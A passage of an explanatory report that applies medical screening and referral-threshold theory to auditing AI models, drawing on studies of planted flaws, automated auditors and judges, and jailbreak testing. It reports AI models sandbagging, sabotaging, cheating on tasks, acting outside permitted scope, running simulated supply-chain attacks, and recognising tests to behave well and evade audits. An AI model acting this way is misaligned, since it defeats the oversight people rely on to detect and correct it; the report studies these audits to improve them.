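The last row comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who tried their add-on on the two sandbagging models that had defeated the human auditors. A single report of sandbagging multiplies the odds that a model is sandbagging by only 2.1, compared with 17.5 for a failed letter test in the example of 10,000 children. But an auditor can ask hundreds of times, and a model that reports sandbagging in a third of its answers would then stand out if few other models come close to that rate. Shenoy and colleagues write that, in general, the add-on has a high false positive rate and tends to falsely report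 behaviours that appeared in its own training.

The models behind the 15.8% were not healthy either, because each had some other planted flaw. Healthy controls are harder to find for AI than for vision, because an optometrist can establish that nothing is wrong with a child's eyes, while a model with nothing planted may still have flaws that nobody has found. Treutlein and colleagues' two benign models misbehaved more than the Claude model Anthropic had released. One of the two, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Flagging that model would be a false referral if the target condition is sabotage of Anthropic, but a correct one if it is dishonesty.

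Released models are also doubtful controls, because a problem that an audit reports in one may well be real. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by auditing the same model with and without the planted flaw, and counting only reports of that flaw. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) used this method to test for a hidden loyalty to a politician. When the automated auditor was told exactly what to look for, the smallest model appeared loyal in 40% of audits with the flaw and 70% without it. This comparison gives the specificity for one flaw at a time, but it doesn't show how often an open-ended audit would raise any false alarm.

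### Conversations that another model scores

The tool in the sabotage game was a version of Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model turns it into a conversation, playing the user and inventing any files or software the situation needs. A "judge" model then scores the conversation for problems such as deception. Anthropic designed Petri to pass the most concerning conversations to people, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, which develops it with the UK AI Security Institute.

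This is a two-stage screen. The judge model refers individual conversations to a human reader, who then has to decide what they show about the model being audited.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model in 181 situations with two auditor models. Three judge models scored each of the 362 conversations. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on how many of the situations invite bad behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A fixed pass mark like the 0.2 on the English letter chart therefore might not mean the same thing after the situations change. Petri users can still rank the conversations and read as many of the worst as time allows.

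In the sabotage game, the researcher could identify only one of the three saboteurs from the tool's own summary and average scores, and caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The judge had nearly always marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but the tool held about 2,100 conversations, and these were too few to change the averages much. If 20 conversations out of 2,100 score 0.9 instead of 0.1, the average rises by less than 0.01.

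Lamerton and Roger compared an AI judge with human labels on 50 conversations. The two agreed on 45 (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%). In all five disagreements, the judge had reported the flaw and the human had not. This is the better kind of error for a first-stage screen because the human reader can correct it.

The judge raised five false alarms among 50 conversations, so it wrongly flagged at least 10% of the clean ones. At that rate, a human reader would have to check 210 or more conversations in an audit of 2,100 clean ones. The judge was looking for one specific behaviour, which should be easier than scoring a conversation for anything concerning, so agreement on Petri's broader scales could be lower.

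Even a good judge will miss a flaw that the test situations never bring out. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator the results of a standard Petri run, its success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The standard situations mostly offered chances for serious sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve. In Lamerton and Roger's study, when the auditors didn't know whom the models were loyal to, Petri's scores for the disloyal models were close to those for the unmodified ones.

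### From planted flaws to natural ones

Flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it and can leave traces that some tools pick up. An accidental flaw may be spread more widely through the model. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a team trying to fool auditors may plant a flaw that is harder to detect than an accidental one.

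Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect. A test's accuracy depends on the mix of mild and severe cases, as it did when American nurses used the Retinomax. A vision service can correct for this if it knows the mix. Nobody knows the mix of natural flaws in AI models, so researchers cannot weight the AuditBench results to match it.

AuditBench provides the best evidence that the figures may not transfer to natural flaws. Its four groups of models have the same 14 behaviours and differ only in how Sheshadri and colleagues trained them. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. If the training method alone can more than halve the detection rate, a rate measured on planted flaws is a poor guide to how often audits would detect natural ones.

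AuditBench gives only limited support to the idea that the experiments can still show which tools are best even if the percentages are wrong. Several tools that helped the investigator with the easiest group of models made it worse on the hardest group, where no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues draw the more cautious conclusion that researchers should try each tool on many kinds of flawed model and remain uncertain about which kind resembles future ones.

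A better defence is to treat the easy experiments as a minimum standard. An audit that can't catch a model openly sabotaging its developer is unlikely to catch a subtle saboteur, so a failure is informative even if the flaw is unrealistic. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their result suggests Anthropic's audit would detect a current Claude model that was an overt saboteur. The result leaves open whether the audit would detect one that made its damage look like honest mistakes.

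Researchers can also test audits on behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's agent that tests models by talking to them found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". This shows that the agent can find such behaviours, but not what share of them it finds. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports signs of censorship in several released models, including Chinese ones, though the signal for censored topics was modest. The method also needs a clean version of the model for comparison, which an outside auditor may not have.

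Developers could also collect models whose flaws were discovered after release and give them to auditors who don't know what the flaws are. This sample would over-represent flaws that users notice, just as children missed by screening who later turn up at a clinic are not typical of all missed children. It would still be a useful check on the results from planted flaws.

### Models that recognise a test

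Many AI models can tell that a conversation is a test, and they may behave differently as a result. Vision screening doesn't have this problem, because knowing that the letter chart is a test doesn't affect how well a child sees.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

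These figures are for models that were told to look for a test, so they may overstate how often a model notices one unprompted. Counting only the models that mention a test understates how often they notice, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six openly available models and found that all of them represent whether they are in a test.

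Several results suggest that most current models seldom change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation, and another in which models that mentioned the test behaved much like those that didn't. When Anthropic made Petri's situations more realistic, Claude models showed signs of recognising the test about half as often (a median drop of 47.3%), while most models misbehaved about as often as before.

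In another experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor model real instructions, tools and code from everyday use. Its audits then passed as real 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, and the audited models' rate of cheating on their tasks didn't change significantly. But most of the audits were still recognisable as tests, so the experiment can't show how the models would behave if they never suspected one.

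These results are reassuring about common faults. A model that flatters people has no reason to stop during a test, but a model with a hidden aim may have a reason to behave well, since its developer could retrain it if the aim were discovered. Suppose an audit would find 60% of flawed models if none of them recognised that they were being audited, but 80% of them do recognise it. The audit's sensitivity would still be 60% for flattery, but it would fall to 12% for a hidden aim if every model that recognised the audit behaved well.

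An average detection rate would hide most of this fall. If 90 of 100 flawed models flatter users and 10 have hidden aims, the audit finds about 55 of the 100, only five fewer than it would have found without recognition. But it finds only one of the 10 with hidden aims, which matter most. Autorefractor screening mostly misses milder cases, but the cases an AI auditor misses may not be the milder ones.

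Holding more conversations helps only if the model recognises some of them as tests and not others. If it has an independent 80% chance of recognising each of 20 revealing situations, it will almost certainly miss at least one. If all 20 share a feature that gives them away, 20 conversations are no better than one. A stricter referral threshold would not help either, because a model that behaves perfectly throughout gets the same scores as one without the flaw.

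False referrals can also occur when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it has inferred that its actions there have no real consequences.

The sabotage game did not include saboteurs that notice an audit, which Treutlein and colleagues list as future work. Their perfect score therefore applies only to models that behave the same whether or not they recognise a test. Li and colleagues want developers to publish, with each test's results, a measure of how recognisable the test is, so that readers can give less weight to a pass on a test the model could easily identify.

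## Calculating a referral threshold for AI systems

A detection rate, even a reliable one, doesn't tell a developer or a regulator which systems to send to experts. They also need to know what a review costs, how much harm it would prevent and how common the problem is. Suppose a system has a chance *q* of having the target condition, a review costs *C*, and finding the problem averts a loss of *L*. If experts always reach the right verdict, reviewing the system averts *qL* on average, so the review is worth its cost when

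*q* > *C* / *L*

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. If a review costs a thousandth of the loss it could avert, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a problem is enough to justify it.

The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and let the result decide. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them, because the result can't change the decision elsewhere. For AI systems, expert review corresponds to treatment, and the first-stage screen corresponds to the test.

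Both limits follow from the odds calculation used for the 10,000 children and the fact that passing a screen multiplies the odds of a problem by (1 − *s*) / *c*. At the lower limit, a system that fails the screen has just reached the break-even chance of a problem. At the upper limit, even a system that passes is at the break-even chance, so it still deserves a review.

### An example with invented prices

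Suppose a review costs $200,000 and finding a problem averts a loss of $50 million (both figures are invented). The review then breaks even if its chance of finding a problem is 0.4%, or one in 250.

The calculation also needs the screen's error rates. OpenAI's framework gives none for its automated tests, so this example uses the teachers' pooled sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.96 from vision screening. With these rates, a failed screen multiplies the odds of a problem by 17.5, and a pass multiplies them by 0.31. The screen can change the decision only if the base rate is between about 0.02% and 1.3%. Whatever the screen's result, no system should go to expert review below that range, and every system should above it.

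The table shows the average net saving for 1,000 systems, ignoring the cost of the screen itself.

| Base rate | Review nobody | Review those that fail | Review everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0 | −$5m | −$195m |
| 0.1% | $0 | $27m | −$150m |
| 0.5% | $0 | $166m | $50m |
| 1% | $0 | $341m | $300m |
| 5% | $0 | $1,735m | $2,300m |

At a base rate of 0.5%, five of the 1,000 systems have the problem. On average, the screen refers 3.5 of them, along with about 40 harmless systems. Reviewing the other 957 would find the remaining 1.5 at about $128 million each, but finding one is worth only $50 million. At a base rate of 5%, ten times as many systems with the problem pass the screen, so reviewing the systems that pass is worth the cost.

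The limits are approximate. Umesh and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the teachers of 0.57 to 0.80 for sensitivity and 0.91 to 0.98 for specificity. If both are at the low ends of these intervals, the screen is useful for base rates between 0.06% and 0.8%. If both are at the high ends, the range is 0.01% to 1.9%. With the pooled sensitivity of 0.65 from all nine studies, the upper limit is 1.1%.

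Changing the averted loss makes much more difference:

| Loss averted | Break-even chance | Review nobody below | Review everyone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 4% | 0.24% | 12% |
| $50 million | 0.4% | 0.023% | 1.3% |
| $500 million | 0.04% | 0.0023% | 0.13% |

At a base rate of 0.2%, no system should get an expert review if $5 million is at stake, the screen should decide which systems get one if $50 million is at stake, and every system should get one if $500 million is at stake.

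The screen also costs money. It is worth at most about *C* × (*s* + *c* − 1), here $131,000 per system, and only when the base rate equals the break-even chance. With these error rates, a screen that costs more than that is never worth running. If the screen costs $10,000, the lower limit roughly doubles to 0.05% and the upper limit falls slightly to 1.2%.

Some AI tests are far cheaper than that to run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest break-in to a simulated company network used about $50 of computing, although somebody first had to build the network. But OpenAI's automated search for ways around the safeguards of GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost more than three of the invented reviews.

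### The same rule as a slope

Most tests give a score, and the developer can choose how bad a system's score has to be for a referral. A curve shows the options, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of harmless systems that fail on the horizontal axis. A strict pass mark puts the screen near the top right of the curve, where it refers almost every system, and a lenient one puts it near the bottom left.

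Making the test slightly harder to pass catches more problems, each worth *L* − *C*, and adds false referrals, each costing *C*. With *p* as the base rate, the change is worthwhile as long as

gain in sensitivity / rise in false referrals > (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*/(*L* − *C*)

The left side is the slope of the curve. It usually falls as the test gets harder to pass, so the best referral threshold is where the slope has dropped to the value on the right.

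The SureSight autorefractor from the American preschool study can serve as an example because the researchers reported its sensitivity at three cutoffs. The last column applies the invented prices as if the SureSight were a test of AI systems.

| Harmless cases that fail | Sensitivity | Slope from the row above | Best when the base rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (refer nobody) | 0% | – | below 0.05% |
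| 6% | 51% | 8.5 | 0.05% to 0.13% |
| 10% | 63% | 3.0 | 0.13% to 0.5% |
| 38% | 85% | 0.8 | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 100% (refer everyone) | 100% | 0.2 | above 1.6% |

With the values assumed here, the manufacturer's cutoff would be the best of the three at a base rate of 1%, even though it fails 38% of healthy children and looked like a poor choice in a preschool.

If the developer could use only the middle cutoff, the screen would be useful for base rates between 0.06% and 1.0%. If it can move the cutoff, the range extends to 1.6%. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* criticizes Pauker and Kassirer's medical model for implicitly treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed, although for many tests the best pair depends on how likely the disease is. Doctors who ignore this will test too few patients. A developer that keeps the same indicative threshold while dangerous capabilities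 become more common makes a related mistake, because the threshold should become easier to cross as the base rate rises.

### Experts who miss problems

If experts find only a share *e* of the problems they look for, a review averts *eL* on average and the break-even chance rises to *C* / (*eL*). If they find half, this chance doubles to 0.8%, and the screen is useful between about 0.05% and 2.5%. When experts miss more problems, fewer systems are worth reviewing, because each review prevents less harm for the same money. The developer might do better to spend the money on safeguards for every system.

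This calculation assumes that the screen and the experts miss problems independently. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, these experts would find no problems in the systems that passed the screen, however high the base rate, and there would be no upper limit. A model that detects that both stages are tests, and behaves well in both, would cause this overlap.

Experts can also raise false alarms. Suppose they wrongly condemn a share *f* of harmless systems, and each wrong verdict costs *D*, perhaps through a delayed release. The break-even chance becomes

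(*C* + *fD*) / (*eL* + *fD*)

If experts find every problem but wrongly condemn 5% of harmless systems, and each wrong verdict costs $10 million, the break-even chance rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. Wrong verdicts add an average of $500,000 to the cost of reviewing a harmless system, which is more than the review itself costs.

### Ten review places for a hundred systems

So far the developer could buy as many reviews as it wanted. Suppose instead that there are 100 systems, ten of them with the problem, and only enough experts for ten reviews. A base rate of 10% is far above the upper limit, so under the cost rule the developer would review all 100. If the experts picked ten systems at random, they would find one with the problem on average. If they picked the ten from the systems that failed the screen, they would find between six and seven on average.

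A shortage of experts therefore makes a screen useful at base rates where it would otherwise be pointless. Each system that passed the screen still has a 3.4% chance of a problem. Once the experts have reviewed every system that failed the screen, adding expert capacity for one more review would cost $200,000 and avert $1.7 million in losses on average.

When there are too few review places, the developer should rank systems by *qL* rather than *q* alone. A system with a 1% chance of a problem that would cost $500 million should come before one with a 20% chance of a problem that would cost $5 million. If some reviews take much longer than others, the ranking should use *qL* divided by the expert time each one needs.

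### How common the problems are

Whether any of this helps depends on real base rates, which vary enormously between types of problem. Universal jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards forbid across a wide range of requests, are at one extreme. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. If every system has the problem, screening for its presence is useless, because every pass is wrong. Expert review is still useful, since the developer needs to know which jailbreaks succeed in order to block them.

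Newer results from AISI support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. According to the software vendor Penligent, AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026.

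A different kind of test gives a lower figure. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and tried it on four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok's defences against hacking requests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

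GPT-5.6 therefore counts as having the problem when AISI's experts attack it with some inside knowledge of its safeguards, but not when FAR.AI runs its toolkit. The base rate depends on how hard the testers try. AISI also saw this with two models released six months apart, since an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one and more than seven hours to jailbreak the other. A more useful target condition would include a limit on effort, such as "someone can break this model for less than $1,000". Two of FAR.AI's four models would have met it.

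FAR.AI suggests that governments could use such a minimum standard to focus limited testing budgets on the models that need the most scrutiny. But expert time may be better used on the models that the toolkit couldn't break, because specialists would learn more from them. Confirming that a model can be broken for $24 doesn't require a specialist, and FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a type of attack with a known defence.

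The base rate of dangerous capabilities varies by area. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. A new OpenAI model probably doesn't need a screen for the first two areas, but a screen for self-improvement could still be useful.

Misbehaviour is harder to express as a base rate, because most testers measure how often a model misbehaves, not how many models do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Among four models released in November 2026, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All four have the target condition if it is defined as ever cheating, but only two do if it is defined as cheating in more than 5% of runs.

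The same caution applies to attacks. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, 0.3% of attempts against the toughest of 24 models broke its safeguards. At that rate, a thousand independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Models sometimes misbehave at high rates even when nobody asks them to. After an incident in its own hacking tests, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had acted outside the permitted scope in ten of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs and Mythos 5 in nine of its 43. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

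Deliberate underperformance is at the other extreme. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests with an automated monitor and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose. By the rule of three, up to 0.11% of such transcripts could contain this reasoning, and more if the monitor misses some cases. The share of models that ever do it could be higher. If all the transcripts came from 30 models, for example, up to about 10% of models could do it even if none of those 30 did.

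At the invented prices, most of the problems testers have measured are far too common to justify screening frontier models, unless review places are scarce. Screening could be worthwhile for rare problems, but nobody has shown that any of them has a prevalence between 0.02% and 1.3%.

### A base rate known only within a range

A developer needs only a rough range for the base rate, not an exact figure. FAR.AI's two failures out of four are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 93%, and that whole range is above the upper limit. When a problem is common, even a tiny sample can be enough to tell whether the rate is above the limit, provided the models tested are typical.

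The choice is harder if the range includes one of the limits. Suppose the base rate could be anything from 0.5% to 5%, with every value equally likely. Each policy's net saving rises linearly with the base rate, so for a single decision only the average matters. The average is 2.75%, so the developer should review every system. That would waste about $116,000 per system if the true rate were 0.5%, but relying on the screen would lose about $565,000 per system if it were 5%.

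The developer can revise the decision as results come in. If it reviewed 300 systems and found no problems, the base rate would probably be below 1%, and it could start to rely on the screen. Simulations may give an earlier estimate. OpenAI's safety report for Astra has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating how the company's staff use Codex, a coding agent.

### Putting a price on a missed problem

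The averted loss is harder to estimate than the base rate. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a review averted a loss of $100 billion, the break-even chance would be two in a million, and every system with more than about a one-in-150,000 chance of a problem would need a review whatever its score. But most systems with a dangerous capability will never cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows even roughly what fraction would, but if it were one in a thousand, and a review always prevented the catastrophe, the average loss averted would be $100 million and the break-even chance would be 0.2%.

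A developer must also avoid counting that uncertainty twice. *The threshold model revisited* warns that the medical rule goes wrong when the definition of a disease already includes the harm it causes. Suppose 2% of systems have a flaw, and one flaw in ten leads to a loss of $500 million. The developer can use a 2% chance of a flaw with an average loss of $50 million, or a 0.2% chance of a harmful flaw with a loss of $500 million. Either way, a review is worth $1 million. If the developer multiplies 0.2% by $50 million, it values the review at only $100,000 and wrongly skips it.

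It is sometimes easier to start with a referral decision and calculate the value it implies. A developer that won't spend $200,000 to review a system with a 1% chance of a problem is acting as if finding the problem were worth less than $20 million. Its managers may be able to tell whether they believe that, even if they can't estimate the loss themselves. They could also compare their past decisions, which probably imply very different values for preventing similar harms.

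### One flaw in many products

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) describes the field as the study of decisions about individual patients. Amblyopia doesn't spread from one child to another, but AI products often share a model and therefore its flaws. *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) makes this point about GPT-5.6's hacking abilities and weak safeguards. Unrelated models can also share flaws. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small, openly available models and that then worked on frontier systems.

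Suppose 100 products use one model, which has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. The expected number of affected products is one, but the actual number will be either zero or 100. If the screen misses the flaw in the first product, it will probably miss it in the rest, so 100 passes may be hardly more reassuring than one.

Sharing a model also makes reviewing it more valuable. If the flaw would cost $50 million in each product, a single review of the model could prevent $5 billion in losses. The break-even chance falls to 0.004%, so almost any shared model is worth reviewing. Reviewing the products separately would cost $20 million and mostly find the same flaw again. A regulator could have experts review the model once and use the screen to find products that add their own risks, such as access to bank accounts or permission to run code.

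The regulator would need to know which products use which model. It could ask this in a questionnaire like Canada's, and the answer would be easier to check than an opinion about whether an effect is "moderate".

### Systems that change after passing

Screening results can go out of date faster for AI systems than for children's eyesight, which changes slowly, because a developer can replace a model overnight. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which Astra was supposed to complete a hacking exercise, with every action simulated and OpenAI's hacking filters turned off. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, so a pass for either older model would have been a poor guide to Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports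 that Astra invented identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

OpenAI retests updated models. About a month after launching GPT-5.6, it reassessed an update, found that the model still didn't reach High in AI self-improvement, and kept the same safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published with an October update, lists tests for jailbreaks, deception and obeying restrictions, among others.

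How long a pass remains valid depends on how often updates introduce problems. Suppose the base rate is 0.2% and each update has a 0.1% chance of adding a problem. A pass lowers the chance of a problem to about 0.06%. Without further screening, the chance exceeds the break-even rate of 0.4% at the fourth update. If the developer repeats the screen after every update, and the screen's misses are independent each time, the chance stays near 0.05%.

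The results of repeated screens probably aren't independent, because a test that misses a problem once tends to miss it again. If the screen can never detect three in ten problems, the chance that the model has one of them rises by about 0.03 percentage points with each update and passes the 0.4% referral threshold at the twelfth, even if the model has passed every screen. With these invented figures, the developer should screen every update and pay for a full review about once every dozen updates.

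### Clean verdicts from fallible experts

If an expert who finds half of all problems reports none, a 5% chance of a problem falls to 2.6%. The break-even chance with such an expert is 0.8%, so a second review is worth paying for and, if that is also clean, a third. The chance falls below break-even only after three clean reviews. This calculation holds only if each later team has an even chance of finding what the earlier ones missed. A second team with the same tools and the same suspicions may add almost nothing.

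Developers can plant flaws to estimate the share that experts find, although natural flaws may be harder to find. If that share could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, the break-even chance is between 0.4% and 4%. A base rate of 20% is above that whole range, so a problem that common justifies a review even if experts find only 10% of flaws.

An expert's verdict can also be correct but apply to a different version of the system, or different conditions, from the ones the developer needs to know about. The Decoder reports that after AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose security design had been reviewed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12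 attempts. But AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9. The result is strong evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, but only weak evidence about what a member of the public could do with the released version. Before a developer can use the verdict in the calculation, it has to decide whether the target condition is the model's dangerous ability or what the public could do with the released version.

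### Too few systems to measure the errors

An English vision service tests thousands of children a year. AISI studied a little over 30 frontier systems in two years, and Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models by December 2026.

To measure a sensitivity of about 70% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 80 systems that have the problem. At a base rate of 0.5%, they would have to examine about 16,000 systems to find them. The screen is therefore hardest to evaluate at the low base rates where it would be most useful. Even if every developer pooled its results, there wouldn't be enough frontier models. There might be enough ordinary products, since Canada's federal government alone has registered 409 AI systems, but many of them may share a few underlying models.

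Reviewing a random sample of the systems that passed helps less than it does in a school. If experts reviewed 50 of these systems and found nothing, up to 6% of those that passed could still have the problem, which is 15 times the break-even chance of 0.4%. To show that the rate was below 0.4%, experts would have to review about 750 systems, at a cost of $150 million. A small sample is still worth reviewing because it could reveal that the screen had stopped working altogether. If one in ten of the systems that passed had the problem, 50 reviews would almost certainly find at least one.

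The developer can also check whether knowing the screen's error rates more accurately would change its decision before paying to measure them. With specificity at 0.96, raising the sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.90 moves the upper base-rate limit for using the screen from about 0.8% to 3.7% and hardly affects the lower limit. At either sensitivity, the developer should use the screen if the base rate is 0.3% and review every system if it is 5%. It needs to know the sensitivity only if the base rate is between 0.8% and 3.7%.
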